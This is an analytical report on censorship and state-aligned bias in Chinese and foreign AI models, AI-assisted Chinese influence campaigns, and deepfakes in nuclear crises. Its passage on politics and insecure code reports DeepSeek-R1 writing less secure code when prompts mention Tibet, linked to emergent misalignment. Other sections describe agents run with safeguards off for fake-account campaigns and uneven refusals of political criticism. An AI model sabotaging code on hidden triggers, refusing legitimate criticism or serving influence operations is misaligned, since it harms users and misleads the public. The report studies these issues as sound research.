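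Some tests contradict this pattern. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The chatbots may have had filters that worked in every language. Such filters would not affect tests of downloaded models.

Whether Chinese models look more open in Chinese or in English can depend on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' English test, the Chinese models refused requests about China 62 percentage points more often than the same requests about a foreign democracy. In Chinese the gap was only about 20 points, but the share of answers that deflected without refusing, such as by sending users to official channels, rose from 2% in English to 23% in Chinese.

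### Who writes the questions and judges the answers

Most of these tests use questions that were expected to produce censored or biased answers, which helps to find censorship but not to estimate how often ordinary users meet it. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, is an extreme case. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated or failed to correct them 60% of the time. Because the audit used only ten claims, all favourable to Beijing, this figure is weak evidence of the models' accuracy in general.

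C-Eval, a paper by Chinese researchers that introduces a Chinese benchmark, argues that English-language tests favour knowledge of the countries that produce them. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and is generally critical of Beijing's information controls, calls this a real problem. But a fair test of cultural knowledge would still have to deal with questions of fact, such as whether China dismissed a minister.

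Judging balance is harder than judging facts. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked hundreds of questions and found that some Chinese models criticised Beijing freely. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, citing the United Nations and other sources. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". By that definition, a true statement about falling poverty in China could count as bias. Yang and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes accurate answers that happen to match the official position.

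Judges disagree about which answers are state-aligned, even with a careful definition. Agreement among Yang and colleagues' three human experts was 0.97 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.39 on whether it was state-aligned, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged all the answers. State-aligned framing was 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in the others according to Claude's judgments, and 1.6 times as common according to GPT-5.5's. The human majority's judgments on a sample of 200 answers also gave a ratio of 1.6.

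Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned. Claude found 44% of them, and 86% of the answers it flagged were among them. If those rates held for all 21,708 trials, about 21% of answers would be state-aligned, compared with the reported 10.9%. So the tests probably understate how common such answers are, and the size of the gap between Chinese and foreign models remains uncertain.

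A model can also look safe because it is censored. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how readily 19 models help with information operations. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, partly because some refused to make claims critical of China, including claims from mainstream reporting. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied with 83% of China-critical requests and 70% of harmless ones. Ten of the 19 models complied with the two kinds of request at similar rates.

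### Models built on Chinese models

Developers around the world build products on open-weight Chinese models. Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies for *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report produced with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign disinformation. Some of the companies were Chinese, and the others were foreign companies that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of official Chinese influence, and the report concludes that developers "struggled to remove" it.

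Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built its model on Qwen2.5. When the testers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer included "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." When they asked about a group of disputed islands using the Japanese name, the answer acknowledged Japanese control, but when they added the Chinese name, the answer gave Beijing's claim to the islands.

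NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, uses DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer in English to a question about Taiwan "as its own country", but repeated the official Chinese position when the testers misspelled "its" as "it's". The report explains this as a return to the model's original training. However, the testers usually asked a question only three times, and models' answers vary so much between attempts that the difference might be due to chance.

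The report found strong signs of inherited bias, but it is less convincing on how hard the bias is to remove, because a company that wants a small, accurate Japanese model may never have tried to change the model's answers about Xinjiang. The report itself says that the cost of retraining discourages companies from doing it thoroughly.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, describes a newer experiment with a more reassuring result. CTGT, an American company that builds specialised models, used distillation to train a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. It then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that wasn't. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. The DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs,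 a mainly Muslim people in Xinjiang, but the distilled model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The findings are compatible, because Abeja and NurAI started from the Chinese weights, while distillation passes on only what the training examples contain. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so probably few of its training examples were political. Its experiment covers only one pair of models and doesn't explain why the censorship disappeared. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says these don't use Chinese models.

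Distillation may sometimes pass on a model's political bias, as the heavily censored smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1 suggest. On Aleph Alpha's benchmark, Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, gave the Party line in 17% of its answers. Jarvis AI reports that Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, fewer than one in 2,600 of the 9.3 million total. That explanation remains a conjecture, because so few examples could have had such a large effect only if the rest of the data contained little on the same subjects.

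Developers can reduce a model's censorship by training it further or altering its weights. On 31 October, Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, released a version of Qwen3.8-27B that it describes as uncensored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). But a model that no longer refuses to answer isn't necessarily balanced. Colville and colleagues say that "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave officially guided answers. Removing the bias would also require adding facts and viewpoints missing from the training data, and testing the model in every language its users speak.

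### Politics and insecure code

Political training might also affect work unrelated to politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China. Without such a mention, about 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities. The rate rose to about 27% when the request said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the difference.

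CrowdStrike suggested that the effect was an accidental result of political training. If post-training taught R1 to respond negatively to certain words, this response might have spread to other tasks. Researchers have seen a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in other models, where training on one kind of bad behaviour produced others. Deliberate sabotage is also possible, but CrowdStrike didn't claim to have found any.

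An unusual detail might also distract a model. Testers would need to compare Tibet with equally unfamiliar places that aren't politically sensitive to rule that out. CrowdStrike tried many phrases, and the Tibetan example had one of the largest effects, so chance may have exaggerated the result.

A second security company, Hirundo, reported a similar effect in October 2026. It found that the security of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder varied with the client named in the developer's instructions. Hirundo has released its own modified version of the model. As of 1 November, nobody else had replicated the result and Alibaba's Qwen team had not responded, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. The two companies' reports justify more testing of Chinese coding models, but they don't establish that China has turned these models into weapons.

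### Chinese state media in foreign models

American models can also produce answers that favour Beijing, even though no Chinese law applies to their training. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, traces this influence from newspapers to chatbots in six steps. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on the study for *Fortune* in August, in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*.

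First, the researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) contained such passages. The share was as high as 24% for some political subjects. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so most of the material had spread to other sites before it was collected.

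Second, they tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

The third study provides the most direct evidence of cause and effect. The researchers gave Meta's open-weight Llama 2 more pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, or general web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. After 64,000 articles, answers from the model trained on scripted news described China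 as a democracy and not an autocracy, while answers from the model trained on general web text still described it as an autocracy.

Because the researchers could not retrain commercial models, they used the fourth study to compare the models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the prompt language. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. When an AI model judged the answers, the figures for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users.

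The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the local-language answers differed little from the English ones or were more critical.

The cross-country result is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from free ones in many other ways. People outside OpenAI and Anthropic also can't tell how closely the Llama experiment resembles the training of those companies' models. But the six studies support one another, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of them. The commercial models in the paper are old, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones for a companion website. Every newer model still gave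 more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

### Whether censorship stops at the border

Models sometimes directly apply the speech restrictions of countries other than their own. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests in Australia on ten models, nearly all of them American. According to Osmonbekov, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism aimed at five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of those aimed at five freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but fulfilled all five about Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid this behaviour.

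Mendès France asked the French model Mistral Medium about the camps in Xinjiang. In Chinese, 69 of 70 answers denied that the camps existed, while none of the ten answers in French or the ten in English did. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of the 1989 massacre, sometimes citing Chinese law. Aleph Alpha's high score for the smaller Mistral model is therefore weak evidence of how Mistral's other models behave in Chinese.

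Chinese restrictions can thus reach foreign users through Chinese models and products built on them, which carry the effects of training that Chinese law required. They can also reach users through Chinese text on the open web, which influences models that Beijing cannot regulate. Waight and colleagues think this web text's influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that governments now have a reason to publish more material for models to learn from.

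The second kind is usually weaker, appears mainly in Chinese, and is easier for a developer to correct. In Mendès France's test, American models denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers in Chinese. Their developers probably used much the same Chinese web text as Mistral, so much of the difference must come from something else in Mistral's training or from a correction that Mistral didn't make.

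## How Chinese influence campaigns use AI, and with what effect

Chinese groups now use AI to write, translate and illustrate material for influence campaigns. These campaigns reach people who didn't ask for the material, whereas censored models affect people who choose to use them. The documented campaigns are large, but most of the posts investigators found had almost no readers, so the amount of activity is a poor guide to its effect.

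### What counts as information manipulation

Information manipulation is a coordinated, deceptive attempt to shape what people believe, whether or not the individual statements are false. An influence campaign is an organised effort of this kind, usually run through accounts or outlets that hide who controls them.

Unlike information manipulation, disinformation requires a statement that the speaker knows is false, and one person can spread it under his own name. Open propaganda is one-sided, but its audience can see which government is speaking. Manipulation usually adds information rather than removing it as censorship does, but the two can overlap, for example when operators file thousands of false complaints to get a critic's account suspended.

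Suppose a Chinese embassy posts, under its own name, an AI-made cartoon of an American president. The cartoon may be unfair, but readers know its source and can discount it. This is open propaganda, whether or not AI made the cartoon. If the embassy also ran 500 fake accounts to praise it, that would be information manipulation, because the accounts would mislead readers about how many people agreed.

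If a hidden network posts only true statements, such as accurate figures on rising electricity prices, from accounts posing as American mothers and office workers, it is engaging in information manipulation but not disinformation. The statements are accurate, but readers wrongly think they come from many independent people. A dissident who writes under a pseudonym isn't doing this, because he hides his name without pretending to be many people. An influencer whom a government secretly pays to repeat what he already believes is a harder case. The definition covers him, but an outsider could seldom prove that he was paid.

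### What AI adds at each stage

OpenAI can see these campaigns unusually well because its investigators can read what banned users typed into ChatGPT. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes the ChatGPT account of a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably operated from China.

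A campaign usually starts with monitoring. An AI model can translate and sort far more posts than people can. One group in the June report asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" on social media. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

During planning, a model can turn a vague instruction into themes for different audiences. Developers have a relatively good chance of stopping a campaign at this stage because the user has to explain its purpose, but a later request for ten short comments about electricity bills looks harmless.

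AI lets influence campaigns write more text and vary its wording. Older campaigns often repeated one text, which made them easy to spot. During Taiwan's 2025 votes on recalling opposition lawmakers, 51 China-linked accounts posing as Taiwanese women on dating sites posted the same slogan 91 times, according to NewsGuard, which cites the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. A model could easily have worded each post differently.

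AI also makes translation faster and more natural. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The post still contained part of an AI prompt for a version of up to 500 words in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience. The line disappeared within two minutes but remained in the post's editing history.

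The campaigns use image models to make cartoons, altered photographs, videos and faces for people who don't exist. The operators in the June report also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage their posting accounts across platforms.

Some campaigns have automated much more. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel used hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open fake accounts and fill them with false posts. The agents ran on open-weight Chinese models, usually with the safeguards turned off. The article relies on American officials and security researchers, many of them unnamed, and describes the campaigns as crude. Since Iran and the Israeli groups also used Chinese models, the use of one doesn't show that a campaign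 is Chinese.

The last stage is reporting to superiors. Operators used ChatGPT to polish their progress reports, which saved them some office work. OpenAI got much of its evidence from these reports.

### The "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025, the user in OpenAI's February report asked ChatGPT to help discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. She had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. The proposed campaign would attack her views on immigration, accuse her of far-right sympathies and stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

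The refusal seems to have hindered the operators little, perhaps because they had other models. The user's reports describe operators systematically running AI models, mostly open-weight Chinese ones, on their own computers. Teams in the user's province claimed to have tried DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and an image-recognition program called YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the teams did run these models on their own computers, no AI company could have seen or refused their requests. OpenAI's evidence therefore comes from operators who chose a foreign service whose provider could monitor them, and they may not be typical.

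The reports mention 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. Many of the tactics were meant to wear down individual critics rather than persuade the public. Operators said they had spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, impersonated American immigration officials to frighten another dissident, and forged American court documents.

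The user was writing for superiors and had reason to exaggerate, but some details match what others can see online. The user claimed that the campaign had launched an unusual Japanese hashtag, and OpenAI found it on accounts created at about the right time. Voice of America had reported in 2023 on the false claims that Jie had died. The staffing figures and most of the offline harassment remain unconfirmed.

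### Data centres and tariffs

OpenAI called one of the campaigns in its June report "Data Center Bandwagon". The campaign's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, often linking to genuine news reports. This tactic closely resembles the hidden network of true statements in the earlier example. The same accounts also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li, but it refused to write personal attacks.

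The operators of the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", used vocabulary typical of China's police. They ordered cartoons that criticised American trade policy and specified that Trump should appear but Xi should not. The accounts that posted this material had links to others that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

OpenAI was therefore both the investigator and a target. It also needs data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. But in its report, OpenAI calls the debate legitimate, says the operators exploited existing concerns, and finds no sign that they shifted public opinion. It could not explain why Chinese operators used an American model to criticise American AI.

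### What the GoLaxy documents prove

GoLaxy is a Chinese company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published findings from 399 pages of its internal documents. The documents describe a system that would profile individuals from their online activity, write messages tailored to each person and send them through realistic fake accounts, with the help of DeepSeek's models. The company had also compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

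The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and whom it was studying. They are weaker evidence that the system worked, since companies often oversell their products. They describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan but don't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy told the *New York Times* that it had not built a bot network or psychological profiling tool and had not done any work on elections.

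OECD's *China Uses AI-Generated Personas to Interfere in Taiwan Elections* (2025) links GoLaxy, under its Chinese name Zhongke Tianji, to interference in Taiwan's 2026 and 2028 elections. It is an AI-generated summary of other reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026) reports that the Vanderbilt team and Doublethink Lab examined social media before Taiwan's November 2026 local elections and found AI personas, but no evidence of the individual targeting that GoLaxy had been exploring.

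### Taiwan's elections of November 2026

Beijing's campaigns in Taiwan have shifted their emphasis from making China look attractive to feeding division and distrust of Taiwan's government and armed forces, according to the Global Taiwan Institute. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) cites Doublethink Lab's finding that the same actors have been involved for six years while their technology has evolved.

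Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). The total measures output, not how many people saw the items, and may also reflect better detection.

Before the election on 28 November, Taiwan's government reported nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, which owns the platform. Officials said that many such accounts first posed as ordinary Taiwanese, then attacked the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) and announced that they would not vote. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026) reports that Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and most had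 no followers. Perhaps the officials were describing other accounts, or Meta removed these before they began posting about politics.

Other figures suggest a real audience, though they may overstate its size. The government told Meta that about 260 accounts had spread 2,150 AI-made videos, which drew 2.35 million interactions, or about 1,100 per video. After the election, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that posts from 100 suspected accounts had attracted more than 25 million views, an average of 250,000 per account and slightly more than one for every person in Taiwan. One user can account for many views, other fake accounts can inflate interactions, and some of the posts may have been about pets or food rather than politics.

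Barnes (2026), in *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan*, reported for the *New York Times* that the fake accounts' method was to begin with subjects such as animals and celebrities, and sometimes sexualised images. Some posted AI-made pictures on Instagram for months before introducing politics on Threads. The researchers called accounts that mixed AI images with human writing "cyberborgs". Some accounts were active mainly during office hours, which suggests that people were still running them.

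Attribution to Beijing is often uncertain. By 16 November the police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation and had sent 145 of these, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects, to the judicial authorities. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) cites a senior police official who told reporters that it was hard to establish whether material came from China because operators disguise their location.

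The DPP, the main target, doubled the number of cities and counties it governs from 5 to 10. The opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, fell from 14 to 11. Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026) puts the DPP's share of the vote at 48.0%, 6.5 points higher than in 2022. The DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, Puma Shen, whom many of the AI videos attacked, lost by eight points. But Taipei is a traditional Kuomintang stronghold, and *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* (Wu, 2026) describes Shen as a long shot from the start.

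This result makes a very large Chinese effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Nobody knows how the DPP would have done without the campaign, and voters cared mostly about local matters. A small effect could decide a close race. In Yunlin County the DPP won by 173 votes, pending a recount, so 87 voters switching sides would have changed the result. Judging campaigns by election results would also lead to contradictory conclusions, since the recall votes of 2025 all failed, as Beijing had wanted.

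### How many people see the posts

Outside Taiwan, the documented Chinese campaigns mostly reached few people. Of the Takaichi campaign material that OpenAI found, no YouTube video had more than four views, and the most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Another report recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. The American tariff campaign received the lowest rating on a six-level scale of how far influence campaigns spread.

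A Russian case in the February report suggests why better writing doesn't solve this problem. With AI, the text took very little effort to produce, but the operators still needed an audience. One operator had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X. The most successful, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least successful, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

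### Whether AI text persuades

In experiments, AI-written propaganda changes opinions. For *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues showed Americans either real propaganda articles from foreign campaigns or articles on the same subjects written by GPT-3, a model now long obsolete. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the articles' main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and nearly 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

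Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with a model changed people's views considerably more than reading a short message. Giving the model personal information about the participant increased the persuasive effect by less than one percentage point, which gives some reason to doubt that profiling like GoLaxy's would transform propaganda. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

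Participants in these studies agreed to read an article or hold a conversation, while most people scroll past a stranger's post. Even if all four views of the most-watched anti-Takaichi video came from Japanese voters, and the video was as persuasive as GPT-3's articles, it would have persuaded fewer than one of them on average (4 × 0.19 = 0.76).

In *Generative Propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign, a website with links to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then more than doubled its output without becoming less persuasive. AI probably matters most when it lets campaigns that already have readers publish more.

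### Why low reach can mislead

Some campaigns aim to change what people talk about rather than what they believe. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University about a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, which spread invented stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Because almost nobody had previously mentioned Zelenskyy together with words such as "Cartier", the researchers could count the posts on X that repeated each story. In the week after each of 11 stories appeared, an average of about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy concerned that story.

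Posts that mocked or corrected a story presumably counted too, so the 8% measures attention rather than belief. The campaign also relied on influencers with existing audiences, which the Chinese operators in OpenAI's reports mostly lacked. The study therefore shows what a better-run Chinese campaign might achieve rather than what known campaigns have achieved.

Harassment also doesn't need a large audience, because a threat can work even if only its target reads it. The user in OpenAI's February report claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. X had restricted the account of one of them, Hui Bo, by late November 2025, but OpenAI could not confirm that false complaints were the reason. Teacher Li was still posting.

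Investigators may also miss the most successful accounts, because crude fakes are easier to catch. A rumour that fades within a week in peacetime could do more damage in a military crisis, when leaders have little time to check it.

The campaigns' low reach may simply mean that they have little effect. Operators whose superiors count posts have reason to keep posting even if nobody reads the posts. The evidence suggests that the campaigns have had a small effect on public opinion in the United States and Japan and a more serious effect on the dissidents they target. In Taiwan they have reached a substantial audience, but nobody has shown how much they changed that audience's opinions or votes.

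### Who supplies the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from American companies with something to gain. OpenAI competes with Chinese developers and describes its products as "democratic AI". Meta has reason to minimise what it failed to catch, and NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources. Taiwan's government, also a source, is led by the party that the posts attack. Outsiders can check some of the claims against the published posts and account names, but only OpenAI can see the prompts.

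Beijing has long denied interfering in Taiwan's elections. Its Taiwan Affairs Office did not answer Reuters' questions about the Threads accounts. In 2023, after the US State Department accused China of manipulating information worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry called the United States an "empire of lies".

The United States has also run covert influence campaigns. In 2024 Reuters reported that the American military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines from 2020 to 2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, many of which posed as Filipinos. The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts suggested that the vaccine might contain pork products forbidden to Muslims. A senior Pentagon official acknowledged the campaign. Citing former officials, Reuters also reported that Trump authorised the CIA in 2019 to use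 fake online identities to turn Chinese opinion against the government.

*Unheard Voice* (2022), by Stanford University and the company Graphika, had already described a network of pro-American accounts. Some used AI-made faces, though the network predated the current language models. It was no better at finding an audience than most of the Chinese campaigns, and its Twitter posts averaged 0.49 likes. The vaccine campaign was more directly dangerous because people were deciding whether to get vaccinated during a pandemic, but no study has established how many it dissuaded.

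## False information in a crisis between nuclear powers

In a military crisis, false information could push nuclear powers towards war by deceiving a leader, by corrupting the data that intelligence and warning systems use, or by making a public so angry that its leaders can't back down. Each requires several things to go wrong in a row.

The same fake becomes more dangerous when people are frightened and short of time. To take an invented example, if a fake has to get past four obstacles and has a one in ten chance at each, it will succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. If a crisis raises its chance at each obstacle to one in three, it will succeed about once in 81 attempts.

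### Deceiving a leader

A fake can directly cause an attack only if it reaches a leader or a close adviser, convinces them, and passes their staff's checks. The threat it shows must also seem so urgent that the leader uses force before learning more.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, *Foreign Affairs*, 29 December 2025) argues that deepfakes, meaning convincing AI-made or AI-altered video, images and audio, could influence an American decision to use nuclear weapons. An American president can order their use without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A president who wants to launch on warning has only minutes to decide. Officials who try to verify a warning look at social media and foreign news as well as satellite data, so a deepfake could influence them. Trump also sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them. Dumbacher fears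 that a leader who had watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an American ally.

Dumbacher's account of the president's authority and the short time to decide is sound, but her argument that a convincing video could lead to a nuclear launch is weaker. Satellites and then radar would detect a real missile attack, and a video can't imitate those signals. American policy also allows the president to wait until a nuclear weapon has hit the United States, because enough American submarines would survive to retaliate. Dumbacher cites two actual deepfakes, a 2022 video of Ukraine's president telling his people to lay down their weapons and a 2023 video of Putin announcing full mobilisation. She doesn't report that either one deceived a government. A deepfake seems more likely to change how a leader interprets an ambiguous event, such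 as an exercise or a clash at sea, where there are no missile tracks to look for.

Some of her remedies would help in those cases too. Congress could require the president to consult its leaders before a nuclear first strike, or give intelligence staff a set time to check the information behind it. Such a delay would do little harm if no enemy missiles were in the air. She also proposes keeping AI out of early warning.

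### Corrupting the data

An attacker trying to mislead a warning system would have to plant false data in a sensor feed or database undetected. Independent sources would have to agree with it or fail to contradict it in time, and commanders would then have to act on it.

The main check on false information is to compare data from different kinds of sensors. On 9 November 1979, a computer at the North American air defence headquarters mistakenly fed a training simulation into the live warning system, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. This was an accident, but the same comparison would expose many deliberate attacks on a warning system.

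The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that a "staggering number" of non-nuclear networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the American nuclear system. An ordinary intelligence database may therefore be an easier place to plant false data than a missile-warning satellite.

An attacker might succeed by keeping analysts too busy to find the truth, even if nobody believes the false reports. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) quotes Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who warns that AI could raise nuclear risks by "overloading analysts, compressing decision timelines". Suppose an office receives 300 reports in an hour, three of them important, and has time to check 30. If it picks them at random, it has about a 73% chance of missing all three. Real analysts would start with their most trusted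 sources, which is the best defence against this method.

### Inflaming a public

For public anger to cause escalation, many people have to believe the fake and demand retaliation, and leaders have to conclude that restraint would harm them more than fighting would. A quick correction can interrupt this process, and so can a limited response that a leader can present as a victory.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how this can happen between nuclear powers. According to *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026), gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Kashmir, on 22 April. India struck Pakistan about two weeks later, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days before a ceasefire on 10 May.

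On 8 May, a video spread in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit the loss of two fighter jets. According to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, news outlets published the admission and then deleted their reports. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, exposed the fake in *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. On 9 May, Chatterjee (2025) reported in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-generated and didn't match the lip movements. The correction came within a day, which is fast by peacetime standards, but the conflict lasted only four days.

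After India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire, someone altered an old clip of Trump so that he seemed to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on civilians. The clip had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025). In July, *Video Of CDS Gen Anil Chauhan Admitting 7 Jet Losses To Pakistan* (Chowdhury, 2025) described a fake video in which India's top military officer admitted losing seven jets.

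Much of the false material didn't require AI. EBU's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* found people passing off old war footage and game scenes as the Indian strikes. Several Indian television channels wrongly reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Both governments still accepted a ceasefire, and nobody has traced a decision by either to a fake. Not everyone wanted revenge. When the strikes began, a popular comment on Pakistan's main Reddit forum asked readers to "look after each other and your own families", though Reddit users aren't typical of the country.

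### The campaign against the Rafale

Pakistan flew Chinese fighters in the conflict and India flew French Rafales, so the fighting also affected the arms trade. In November 2025, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused China of running a disinformation campaign against the Rafale to promote its own J-35. In the original passage, quoted by ThePrint, the commission cited French intelligence and said that China had used fake accounts to spread "AI and video game images" of wreckage.

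The commission has since corrected that passage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) still says that China "actively participated" in a disinformation campaign, but now describes mislabelled photographs and video game clips. It no longer mentions AI images, fake accounts or French intelligence, and it names the J-10 instead of the J-35. Articles that repeat the AI claim as the commission's finding are out of date.

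The Associated Press reported in July 2025 that the online campaign included AI-generated content and that more than 1,000 new accounts had promoted Chinese military technology. The Independent's *France says China used embassies to undermine sales of French fighter jet* reports that French military officials couldn't link the online material directly to the Chinese government. French intelligence accused Chinese defence attachés, though, of criticising the Rafale in meetings with foreign officials. China's defence ministry called the claims "groundless rumors and slander".

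The campaign may have influenced Indonesia's decision to buy 42 J-10s, which it confirmed in October 2025 while keeping its Rafale order. Its defence ministry had said it would consider reports of the J-10's performance in the conflict, and the commission thinks some of those reports may have come from the campaign. Accurate reports could also have had this effect, since the head of the French air force said India had lost a Rafale.

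### Whether a fake has ever changed a military decision

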